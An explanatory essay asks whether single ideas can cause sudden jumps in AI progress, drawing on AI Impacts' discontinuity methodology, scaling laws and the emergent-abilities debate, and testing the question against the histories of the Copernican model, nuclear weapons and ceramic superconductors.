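# Software epiphanies: whether single insights can abruptly speed up AI progress

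## What a jump in progress is and how it is measured

A software epiphany is a single idea about algorithms or training that sharply raises what AI systems can do with given hardware. It could be a new neural network design or a new way of training an existing one. Researchers disagree about how much these ideas matter. Some think one further insight could, with little warning, bring general AI, meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Others think AI advances mainly through more computing power and many modest improvements, and that the famous ideas look sudden because people forget what led up to them.

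"Sudden" progress can refer to three different patterns. A *jump* is a one-time rise in a measure well above its past trend. A *change of rate* is a lasting increase in how fast the measure improves, with or without a jump at the start. *Acceleration from feedback* occurs when each step of progress speeds up the next, as might happen if AI systems took over AI research.

A hypothetical index of AI ability shows how much these differ. The index normally rises 10 points a year. One idea adds 20 points at once but leaves the yearly rise at 10. Another adds nothing immediately but increases the yearly rise to 15. With feedback, each year's rise is 20% larger than the previous year's. The table gives the points gained since the start.

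| Years | Old trend | 20 points at once | 15 points a year | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| 10 | 100 | 120 | 150 | 260 |

After one year, almost everyone would pick the 20-point idea as the breakthrough. The faster rate has put the index only 5 points above trend, which could be chance in noisy data, and feedback has not yet shown up. The two ideas are level after four years, since 20 + 10 × 4 = 15 × 4. By year ten, the faster rate has put the index five years ahead of the old trend and adds another half-year every year, while the one-off gain is still worth two years of progress at the old rate.

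In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts reviews the arguments for sudden progress. It says feedback is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, but grants that fast enough growth would look much like one.

### Sizing a jump in years

Nobody can compare points on an index with degrees of temperature or miles per hour, so researchers convert jumps into time: how long would the old trend have taken to produce the same gain? The group behind AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* popularised this conversion through a survey of 38 technology trends. In its worked example a measure stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later a new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, and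 five of those years really did pass, so the jump is 95 years. For a linear trend:

jump in years = (gain ÷ old yearly gain) − years elapsed

An exponential trend multiplies the measure by the same factor in every equal period, so the calculation counts doublings in place of units:

jump in years = (number of doublings × old doubling time) − years elapsed

Suppose a measure that doubles every two years rises sixteenfold in one year. Sixteenfold is four doublings, which would have taken eight years on the old trend. They took one year instead, so the jump is seven years.

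The choice between the two formulas can determine whether a jump counts as substantial. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it puts progress at least ten years ahead of the trend, and large if it is at least a hundred years ahead. Suppose a measure starts at 100, reaches 200 after ten years and 400 after twenty, then hits 800 in year twenty-one. If the trend is exponential, the last doubling came nine years early, so the jump is not substantial. If the trend is linear, with an average gain of 15 units a year, the measure is almost 26 years ahead, so the jump is substantial. AI Impacts leans towards exponential trends in ambiguous cases, but the decision rests on a researcher's judgement of fit.

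Some of the group's other rules also matter for AI. A measure needs at least two earlier data points, or there is no trend to depart from. The group sets aside measures that start from zero, because the first unit would count as infinitely many years of progress. It reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from an established trend, because with sparse or erratic data almost any new point will fall off the trend line. It normally recognises a faster trend only at the third point, so a single surprising result is not enough to establish a change of rate.

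Whether progress jumped also depends on the measure. For cotton ginning alone (the removal of seeds from cotton), the group lists eight possible measures, from output under laboratory conditions to the number of injured workers. An invention could change one of them greatly and another very little.

Jumps in progress and changes in its rate sometimes happen together. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) includes a superconducting material from 1987 that raised the record working temperature by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Around the same time, the record began rising by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

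### Pricing an idea in computing power

*Training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, gives AI a yardstick that most technologies lack. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these parameters to bring the function's output closer to the right answer on a huge number of examples. A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and each error leads to a small adjustment. Training Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

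The *error*, or loss, measures how badly a model predicts. In language modelling it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. At 90% the loss is 0.11, and at 100% it is zero.

Loss tends to fall in a regular way as models grow. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that gives a model's error as a function of training compute, model size or data, often a power law such as

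$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0,$$

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants that researchers fit to past models. Every tenfold increase in N then multiplies the loss by the same factor. With α at −0.05, for instance, each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 11%. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by over 100 experts, caution that these are empirical regularities that may break down beyond the range already observed. The formulas also predict technical error, which is some distance from usefulness.

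Researchers can use such curves to express the value of an idea as a *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a loss that the new method reaches with 10²³, the gain is ten. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, shows this gain as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against compute.

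The curve can also become steeper, and then the gain depends on scale. An idea that gives a threefold gain in a small experiment might give a hundredfold gain in the largest training run, or the reverse. A compute-equivalent gain therefore means little unless we know the amount of compute at which it was measured.

The gain can also be converted into years of progress. Bengio and colleagues put the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year, and they cite estimates of about threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency, with a plausible range of two to six. Together, these make fifteenfold a year. At that rate, an idea equivalent to ten times the compute is a jump of about ten months. A jump of ten years, the smallest that AI Impacts would call substantial, would take a gain of more than 500 billion. The threefold figure is uncertain and already includes whatever earlier epiphanies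 contributed, but no plausible correction would change these results much. Recent AI progress is so fast that even a very good idea saves little time, so a jump of one or two years in AI deserves as much attention as a much longer jump in bridge building.

### Why smooth progress can look sudden

Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and its reliability is the same at each step and independent of the other steps. Its chance of finishing the task is that reliability raised to the 20th power. Raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 95% therefore raises the chance of finishing from about 1% to about 36%.

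If the reliability rises by five points a year from 80% to 95%, the success rates in successive years are about 1%, 4%, 12% and 36%. The last rate is a jump of roughly three years' progress relative to a straight line through the first three, although the model improved by the same five points as in every other year. There is no jump relative to an exponential trend.

Small tests make the illusion worse. On a test of 50 such tasks, a model with a true success rate of 1% will more often than not fail every one, so the ability will seem absent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that when researchers report only whether a smoothly changing score clears a threshold, the reported ability can jump even though the score changes gradually.

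The success rate is still a useful measure. Someone who needs all 20 steps has little use for a model that finishes one time in a hundred, so for that person the change from 1% to 36% is real and possibly abrupt. But it doesn't show that something changed suddenly inside the model or that a new idea caused the improvement.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers disagreed about this calculation in the early 2020s. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On a test of simple arithmetic, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed near zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models followed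 the same pattern, rising at about 10²³ FLOP.

In one of their cases, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context when given a single worked example. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected the network design or the training objective, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, with roughly eight times the compute, so more compute was enough where the developers had suspected that a new idea was needed.

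Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the cliffs came from the scoring. Their model is the 20-step calculation with tokens in place of steps. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly when only a perfect answer counted, but when they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the curve became smooth. With more test problems, even the small models scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing measure. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only for choosing the right multiple-choice option.

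Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete because it did not show why the scores began to rise sharply where they did.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey since updated to 2026, doubt that the smoother scoring measures arithmetic at all. A model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. The later studies they review have mixed results. Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed a small set of facts into a large amount of web text and did find sharp transitions, in the loss itself.

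Zhao and colleagues (2026), also in that survey, may best explain why both camps could find support. They trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size with different random seeds. Near the threshold, the runs split into a group that learned the task and a group that did not, while the share that learned it rose smoothly with size. Researchers who train one model per size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a gradual rise by chance.

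Bengio and colleagues accept that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and they report that researchers disagree on how unpredictable the leaps are. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a review from October 2026, also treats the suddenness as contested. Bengio and colleagues' example is odd for a debate about scale. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, which is a change of technique and so closer to a software epiphany than to the arithmetic curves of 2022.

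### Five questions for a claimed epiphany

1. What was the idea? It has to be separable from the hardware, data and engineering that arrived with it. The best evidence is an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or reverts one component to measure what it contributes.
2. What did people measure? If the score is pass-or-fail, a graded measure such as loss or per-step reliability should show the jump too before anyone credits a sudden change in the model.
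3. How large was the jump, in years of progress at the earlier rate, and was the earlier trend clear enough to depart from?
4. What happened to the rate afterwards? This takes several later data points, and for recent ideas they may not exist yet.
5. What had to be in place first? Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, beat ordinary prompting in the experiments that Wei and colleagues collected only from about 10²³ FLOP of training compute. On the smaller models of a few years earlier, the same idea would have looked like a failure.

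## The Sun-centred model of the planets, from Copernicus to Newton

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus, a canon at Frombork cathedral in Poland, published *De revolutionibus*, in which the Earth spins daily and circles the Sun once a year. People often cite the book as the classic breakthrough by insight alone. We can check that claim using a gap astronomers have long measured, between a planet's predicted position in a table and its observed position in the sky. They give the gap in degrees and arcminutes (′), with 60′ to the degree. The full Moon is about 30′ across.

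### What Copernicus changed and what he kept

Planets usually drift eastward against the stars, but occasionally a planet stops, moves backwards for some weeks and resumes its course. Claudius Ptolemy, working in Alexandria around AD 150, reproduced this motion in a model with the Earth at rest. A planet moves around a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre travels round a large circle, the *deferent*. The planet appears to go backwards when it passes through the part of the epicycle nearest the Earth. Ptolemy also placed the deferent's centre away from the Earth, and made the epicycle's centre move at a speed that looks uniform only from a third point, the *equant*.

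Copernicus explained the backward motion of the outer planets by the motion of the Earth. The Earth overtakes Mars roughly every two years and seven weeks, and Mars then seems to move backwards. This also explains why Mars, Jupiter and Saturn go backwards only when they are opposite the Sun in the sky, which Ptolemy had to add to his model as a separate assumption. Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun because their orbits lie inside the Earth's.

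The new model also fixed the planets' relative distances from the Sun. Ptolemy made Mars's epicycle two-thirds the size of its deferent, but an astronomer could enlarge or shrink the whole mechanism without changing where Mars appeared in the sky. For Copernicus, two-thirds is the size of the Earth's orbit relative to Mars's. Every planet's apparent motion involves that same Earth orbit, so all the other orbits can be measured against it. The resulting sizes show that the closer a planet is to the Sun, the faster it moves. The historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich (2011), in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it*, calls this pattern a primary reason Copernicus chose the Sun-centred model.

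Copernicus kept much of the old geometry. His planets still move on circles, including off-centre circles and small epicycles. He removed the equant, which he thought violated the ancient principle of uniform circular motion, but needed other circles to replace it. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, counted the circles needed for longitude, a planet's position along the Sun's yearly path, and found 18 for Copernicus and 15 for Ptolemy. By contrast, a popular story has Copernicus cutting the number of circles from eighty to thirty-four.

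### Whether the predictions improved

Astronomers predicted planetary positions from tables. The Alfonsine Tables, from thirteenth-century Toledo, were based on Ptolemy's model. In 1551 the German astronomer Erasmus Reinhold published the Prutenic Tables, based on Copernicus's model. Gingerich took almanacs that sixteenth-century astronomers had computed from each set and compared them with modern calculations of the planets' actual positions. The worst errors for Mars were about the same in both, close to 5°, or roughly the width of ten full Moons.

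*Ptolemy versus Copernicus*, an essay in Inference, gives Copernicus more credit. It collects 301 longitude comparisons from the notebooks of Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman who ran the finest observatory of the age and checked the Copernican and Ptolemaic tables against the sky. The Copernican tables were closer in 116 of the 148 comparisons for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The Ptolemaic tables were closer in 54 of the 73 for the Sun, and in 84 of 132 comparisons of the three planets' latitude, their distance above or below the Sun's path.

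Counting wins leaves out the size of the errors. Taking the median of the errors in Tycho's list gives this:

| Planet | Longitude comparisons | Median error, Ptolemaic tables | Median error, Copernican tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 59 | 3.0° | 0.9° |
| Jupiter | 43 | 1.0° | 0.3° |
| Saturn | 46 | 1.3° | 0.2° |

The typical error in this sample fell by a factor of three to seven, while the worst error for Mars barely changed. Tycho did not sample evenly. More than half of the Mars comparisons come from 1591, when the Copernican tables were very accurate, and 1593, when both sets of tables were badly wrong. For Saturn in 1600, the two sets were almost equally wrong.

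It is also doubtful that the Sun-centred idea produced this gain. An astronomer can convert a Sun-centred model into an Earth-centred one, or the reverse, almost circle for circle, and Gingerich notes that both predict essentially the same positions. Tycho's system, for example, kept the Earth at rest, with the Sun going round the Earth and the other planets going round the Sun. The bodies keep the same relative positions as in Copernicus's system, so the same numbers give the same predictions.

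The better explanation is that Copernicus updated the numbers. The Alfonsine Tables kept almost all of Ptolemy's values, and a small error in a planet's average speed puts its predicted position further off each century. Copernicus knew the tables had drifted. Darling's *Alphonsine tables* describes a note he wrote in his copy, probably in 1504, recording Mars more than 2° ahead of its predicted place and Saturn 1½° behind. An astronomer who believed in a motionless Earth could have made the same corrections from the same observations.

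### Tycho's observations and Kepler's orbits

Tycho hoped to choose between the systems by measuring the distance to Mars. In Ptolemy's system Mars is always farther away than the Sun, while in Copernicus's it comes to within about half the Sun's distance. If the Earth turns, it carries an observer up to its own width between evening and dawn, so a nearby planet should shift slightly against the stars. Tycho tried to measure this shift for Mars in 1582, 1585 and 1587. He had no chance of success, because the shift is too small for the naked eye. Astronomers of the time expected a much larger one because they thought the Sun was twenty times closer than it is. In 1587 he got the Copernican answer, but only because he made a mistake in correcting for the way air bends light.

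The campaign produced a long record of Mars's positions, typically accurate to 2′ or better. It also exposed large errors in the existing tables. In August 1593 Tycho found Mars at a longitude of 346° 7½′, while the Copernican tables put it at 342° 0′ and the Alfonsine at 351° 26′. The error recurs for a few weeks every 32 years, and Gingerich remarks that it had apparently gone unnoticed for centuries. Hardly any observations survive from before 1450, so there was little chance of catching it.

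Johannes Kepler, a German schoolteacher and convinced Copernican, joined Tycho in Prague in 1600 and took over his data when Tycho died the next year. He soon traced the trouble to the Earth's orbit. In Copernicus's model, every planet sped up near the Sun except the Earth, which moved at constant speed. Copernicus had kept this from Ptolemy, whose planets moved uniformly round their epicycles. Kepler thought the Sun physically drove the planets, so the Earth had to speed up near it too. If so, half of the apparent unevenness in the Sun's motion through the year comes from real changes in the Earth's speed, and the centre of the Earth's orbit should lie only half as far from the Sun as Copernicus had put it.

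Kepler checked this by triangulation. Mars returns to the same point in its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is 43 days short of two full orbits. Sightings made 687 days apart therefore show Mars at the same point in space, seen from different places, and with enough of them he could plot the Earth's path. Gingerich credits this correction with reducing the worst error for Mars from nearly 5° to about 0.5°.

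A much smaller discrepancy led Kepler to the ellipse. After at least seventy trials, he had a circular orbit that matched Mars's longitudes to 2′ but gave the wrong distances. When he corrected the distances, the longitudes were off by up to 8′ as seen from the Sun, which can grow to almost half a degree as seen from the Earth. He could have put 8′ down to measurement error in older observations, but he trusted Tycho's too much for that. He tried several ovals before settling on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. As the planet moves along it, the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. By Gingerich's figures, the ellipse reduced the worst error from about 30′ to 2′.

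Kepler built these results into his Rudolphine Tables (1627). *Johannes Kepler* (2008), in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, gives a looser limit of 10′ on the published tables' error for Mars. That is a thirtyfold improvement on the old 5°, or 150-fold if the 2′ figure is right. The tables were publicly tested on 7 November 1631, when Pierre Gassendi in Paris watched Mercury cross the face of the Sun. Kepler's prediction was off by 10′, while the older tables were off by about 5°.

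Geometrically, Kepler could have done this with the Earth at the centre, since his orbits can be redrawn around a motionless Earth. But in Ptolemy's system the Earth's orbit is built into the separate mechanisms of the other planets, so a single mistake about it appears as a different error in each. Copernicus had combined those pieces into one orbit, which Kepler could correct once. Kepler suspected that orbit because he thought the Sun exerted a force on the planets, and this idea also depended on the Sun's central role. The Sun-centred idea did eventually improve the predictions, by leading Kepler to the error in the Earth's orbit.

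### The telescope and Newton

In 1610 Galileo Galilei began publishing what he had seen through a telescope. He found that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. In Ptolemy's arrangement Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so its lit side faces mostly away from us and it can never look nearly full. The phases ruled out that arrangement but did not show that the Earth moves, because, as Kepler pointed out, Tycho's system explains them equally well. Historians still argue over how seriously to take Tycho's system. Vanin (2026), in *The Tychonic system*, calls it implausible and defends Galileo's decision to leave it out of his *Dialogue* on the two world systems.

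The Rudolphine Tables were based on Tycho's naked-eye observations, so the telescope did not at first make the tables more accurate. Measurements became more precise later in the seventeenth century, when astronomers replaced the open sights on their measuring instruments with telescopes. By about 1700, John Flamsteed at Greenwich could measure positions to roughly a sixth of an arcminute.

Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) explained why the planets follow Kepler's laws. Kepler had proposed that a rotating magnetic force pushed the planets along, because he did not know that a moving body keeps moving by itself. Newton combined that principle with a gravitational pull that weakens with the square of the distance, and derived Kepler's laws from the two. He had learned those laws from English textbooks published in 1661 and 1676.

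Newton's theory also implies that the ellipses are only approximate, because the planets pull on one another. Astronomers could now calculate these deviations, whereas Ptolemy or Copernicus would have had to fit another circle. Mathematicians spent much of the following century turning the *Principia* into better planetary tables.

### An idea without the means to use it

Aristarchus of Samos proposed a Sun-centred model in the third century BC, some eighteen hundred years before Copernicus. His account is lost, and historians know of it mainly from a short description by Archimedes. As far as anyone knows, he left no worked-out orbits or tables. Putting the Sun at the centre and the planets on plain circles is not enough to predict where Mars will be on a given date. Ptolemy's Earth-centred model predicted this to within a few degrees, and astronomers used it for fourteen centuries.

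Gingerich argues that the Copernican system required no astronomical discovery made after antiquity, so someone could have defended it centuries earlier. He finds it "shocking" that Copernicus's predictions were so little better than Ptolemy's despite the centuries between them. On his account, most of what had changed by 1500 was outside astronomy. Printing gave Copernicus his own copies of the Alfonsine Tables and of a good summary of Ptolemy, and later it kept his book from being forgotten. The important difference from Aristarchus is that Copernicus worked the idea out in full, planet by planet, so Reinhold could turn the result into tables, Tycho could show where they failed, and Kepler could repair them.

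Few astronomers believed in the Sun-centred model at first, although many owned Copernicus's book. Gingerich (1981) reports in *The Censorship of Copernicus' De revolutionibus* that several hundred copies of each of the 1543 and 1566 editions had spread across Europe by the end of the century. Yet the historian Robert Westman could name only ten people before 1600 who believed that the Earth really moves, including Kepler and Galileo. In *Copernicus' First Friends*, Tredwell and Barker remove Thomas Harriot from his list and add Gemma Frisius and William Gilbert. They put the total up to 1609–10 at probably no more than a dozen.

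Gingerich's survey of surviving copies of Copernicus's book, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Copernican Revolution*, helped establish that most sixteenth-century astronomers thought his great achievement was removing the equant. Kepler later had to give the Earth's orbit an equant on his way to the ellipse, so the change that Copernicus's contemporaries admired most did not lead to the later theory.

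Their caution about a moving Earth was reasonable. Nobody could feel the motion, Aristotle's physics did not allow for it, and nobody could detect the yearly shift in the stars that it should cause. Astronomers first measured that shift in the 1830s. In *Copernicus and the Aesthetic Impulse*, Gingerich recalls that even Galileo marvelled at those who had accepted the doctrine against the evidence of their senses.

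### Kuhn's revolutions and the case for continuity

Thomas Kuhn made Copernicus a central example in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists in a mature field share a *paradigm*, a body of theory, methods and model solutions that determines which problems are worth working on. They spend most of their time solving puzzles within it. Results that don't fit accumulate until the field enters a crisis, and then a new paradigm replaces the old one. Because supporters of the old and new paradigms judge theories by partly different standards, evidence alone may not settle the dispute. Kuhn thought Ptolemaic astronomy had reached such a crisis by the early 1500s, with astronomers correcting the system in one place only for errors to appear in another.

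Gingerich looked for the patches by recomputing the Alfonsine Tables, and found Ptolemy's plain model, with one epicycle for each outer planet. He then used the tables to generate daily positions for three centuries, and these agreed closely with the almanacs of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful almanac-maker of Copernicus's day. If a better, patched-up system had existed, Stoeffler would surely have used it. *Was There a Crisis before the Copernican Revolution?* (1988), a reappraisal of Gingerich's criticism, says that without a crisis, the historical support for Kuhn's philosophy would be seriously weakened.

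On this point Gingerich has the better evidence. The errors were real and Copernicus had noticed some of them, but errors of that size were not new, and his system did not remove the worst of them. As Inference shows, in 1957 Kuhn called the Prutenic Tables measurably superior for most purposes, but in 1962 he wrote that Copernicus had scarcely improved on Ptolemy. The Inference essay takes Tycho's comparisons as proof that astronomers had a purely observational reason to convert, but this goes too far, since Tycho made the comparisons himself and still kept the Earth at rest.

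Kuhn's theory fits the period after 1543 better. A handful of people adopted the new system for its harmony, decades before it gave much better predictions, and some then began asking questions their teachers thought misplaced. Michael Maestlin, who had taught Kepler Copernican astronomy, urged him to leave physical causes alone and stick to geometry. They disagreed about what an astronomer should explain, even though both placed the Sun at the centre.

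Historians who stress continuity can point to the mathematics. Blair, in *Tycho Brahe's Critique of Copernicus and the Copernican System*, notes that the French mathematician François Viète saw Copernicus as a paraphraser of Ptolemy. Some of Copernicus's tools came from the Islamic world. For Mercury he used the Tusi couple, named after the thirteenth-century Persian astronomer Nasir al-Din al-Tusi, in which one circle rolling inside another produces motion along a straight line. The methods and accuracy of planetary astronomy changed little between Ptolemy and 1600, before Kepler sharply changed both.

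### The jump, the later rate and the delay

| Tables or theory | Date | Worst error for Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonsine Tables | 13th century | about 5° |
| Prutenic Tables | 1551 | nearly 5° |
| Kepler, with the Earth's orbit corrected | early 1600s | about 0.5° |
| Kepler, with elliptical orbits | 1605, in tables from 1627 | 2′ to 10′ |

On this measure there was no jump in 1543 or 1551, but there was an enormous one with Kepler. We can't sensibly put an exact number of years on it, because the earlier trend was nearly flat. Even on the generous assumption that the Prutenic Tables were three times as accurate as anything since Ptolemy, errors would have halved only about every 880 years. Kepler's thirtyfold improvement, which came 76 years after those tables, amounts to almost five halvings, or some 4,300 years of progress at that pace.

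Accuracy also improved faster afterwards. Astronomers took fourteen centuries to improve on Ptolemy's accuracy, but they surpassed the Rudolphine Tables within a century, according to UNLV's *Kepler Rudolphine Tables*. The faster pace is hard to credit to any single idea, since better instruments, regular observation and Newton's theory all contributed.

The Sun-centred idea led to more accurate predictions only 84 years after Copernicus's book, and nearly nineteen centuries after Aristarchus. After Kepler arrived at elliptical orbits, he needed another 22 years to publish usable tables. Tycho's heirs held up Kepler's book on Mars until 1609. Kepler then recast the tables to use logarithms, which John Napier had introduced in 1614, and had to move the printing out of Linz after a siege in which the press burned down. Most Europeans interested in astronomy did not accept a Sun-centred system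 until about 1660, a generation before Newton explained why the planets move as they do.

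## Sudden jumps in the history of technology

Planetary astronomy is one famous case, but researchers need many cases measured in the same way to learn how common jumps are. The broadest attempt is AI Impacts' investigation of 38 technology trends (37 by one count in its own summary), which range from ship sizes to syphilis deaths. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the results.

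### How AI Impacts chose and measured the trends

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of sudden advances by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching online images for abrupt-looking graphs. It then looked for relevant measures with historical data, and often set a suggestion aside when it found none. It left about fifty suggestions unexamined or only partly examined. It acknowledges that this procedure skews the sample heavily towards large jumps.

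The 38 trends come from only 21 areas, so they overlap. Four track the heights of tall structures, and three track how fast passengers, messages or weapons could cross the Atlantic.

The researchers calculated the old rate of progress as the average rate between an earlier record and the latest one. They subtracted the years that had actually passed, so if a record stands for a century and the next one makes up all of that century's expected progress at once, it doesn't count as a jump.

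When a record has barely moved for centuries, a tiny gain can count as a huge jump. In 1569, Beauvais Cathedral raised the height record for structures then standing by about two metres, and that put it more than a century ahead of the trend. A researcher therefore judged by eye which jumps were robust, meaning clear departures from an established trend. AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 20 were robust. Of the 39 jumps of at least a century, 14 were robust.

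### How often large jumps occurred

Those 14 jumps came from ten events, because some events broke records in several trends at once.

| Event | Date | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
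| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| R-7 ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
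| Yttrium barium copper oxide | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one robust jump of a century or more. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year. But these jumps produced about 14% of the progress in the average trend, and 38% in the trends that had at least one. The two AI trends, computer chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years.

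These frequencies are at best an upper bound for technology in general, since people had suggested most of the cases because they looked sudden. AI Impacts calls the bound loose, because it examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps. The selection for sudden cases may also have been weak, as Grace notes that many of the suggested jumps turned out not to be jumps, while the group found others where it had not been looking for them.

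The 14% figure is probably more useful for AI than the yearly one, because the share of progress that comes in jumps depends less directly on how fast a field moves. But the century threshold still affects which jumps count.

### Nuclear weapons

Engineers compare explosives by *relative effectiveness*, the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of weight of the explosive. Over roughly a thousand years, the best figure rose from about 0.5 for early gunpowder to about 2 just before nuclear weapons. The bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 reached about 4,500.

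On an exponential trend, going from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The bomb then added

$$\log_2\frac{4500}{2} \approx 11.1 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 11.1 \times 500 \approx 5{,}600 \text{ years}.$$

*The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) estimated that nuclear weapons were equivalent to about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000. Subtracting the few years that actually passed makes no real difference. The second estimate is larger because its inputs differ slightly. It uses a value of 1.85 for the best chemical explosive, which makes the earlier trend slower, so each doubling represents more years. Leaving out early gunpowder still gives more than 3,000 years. On a linear trend of 1.5 units per thousand years, reaching the bomb would have taken about three million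 years. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain by a factor of hundreds, but it is large on any reasonable choice of curve.

Physics explains most of the jump from chemical explosives to nuclear weapons. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release it from the atomic nucleus. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) estimates that nuclear sources typically store about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram. She also argues that the first nuclear weapons could not have been weak, because a nuclear explosion needs a *critical mass* of material to sustain its chain reaction. Jet-propelled cars, by contrast, first beat piston-engined cars by a small margin and then widened their lead.

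A reader objected that nuclear bombs can be very weak. The American Davy Crockett had a yield of only about ten tons of TNT, and a bomb made with poor-quality plutonium would blow itself apart early. Another reader replied that the Davy Crockett was also small, so its explosive power per unit of weight was closer to that of other nuclear weapons. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a bulky, inefficient device could have come first.

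In a later post, *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an AI Impacts researcher argues that it could have. He says that the first version of a new technology is usually terrible and engineers learn from it, but that the Manhattan Project skipped this stage because fissile material was extremely scarce and the government wanted a usable weapon quickly and in secret. A commenter replies that Little Boy, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, was already the crude prototype, with hardly any moving parts, and was still far more powerful than any conventional bomb.

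Physicists began to think nuclear weapons plausible around 1939, so only about six years separated the idea from the jump. But the idea was a small part of the work. The Manhattan Project cost about $26 billion in 2014 dollars, and 90% of that went to building factories and producing nuclear material.

The jump also disappears if we measure explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that, at 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. Making one more early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average cost per ton, including development, was about $111,000. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it gives no sign that nuclear weapons were cheaper.

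The same commenter finds this kind of comparison worthless. He argues that anyone free to choose the measure and the time window can make any invention look gradual, and that the world after 1945 was shaped by one bomb's ability to destroy a city. He thinks people could have learned far more about the coming weapons from measurements of atomic masses than from any trend in explosives. His warning about choosing measures after the fact is fair. But AI Impacts counts nuclear weapons as an enormous jump, and the cost figures are relevant to a separate question that mattered to governments with limited budgets.

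### Ceramic superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance below a threshold temperature. Physicists discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury, which has a threshold of 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1973 the highest known threshold had slowly risen to about 23 K. Most physicists expected it to stop rising soon, because they thought the leading theory, from 1957, ruled out superconductors above about 30 K.

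In 1986 researchers found a ceramic containing copper and oxygen that superconducted at about 35 K, 26 years ahead of the trend. The following year a related ceramic, yttrium barium copper oxide, reached 93 K. The record temperature had risen by about 31 degrees in the 75 years to 1986, or 0.41 degrees a year. At that rate the next 58 degrees would have taken about 141 years instead of one, so this was a jump of about 140 years.

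AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the later rate as 5.7 degrees a year. Six years at that rate add more than the entire rise between 1911 and 1986. By 1988, other ceramics of this type had raised the record to around 125 K.

The surprising discovery of 1986 gave a modest gain, and most of the improvement came a year later, from people trying similar materials. Copernicus's idea also led to improvements mainly through later work, but those took 84 years. Once researchers knew which family of materials to search, they could test each new candidate much faster than astronomers could test a theory of planetary orbits.

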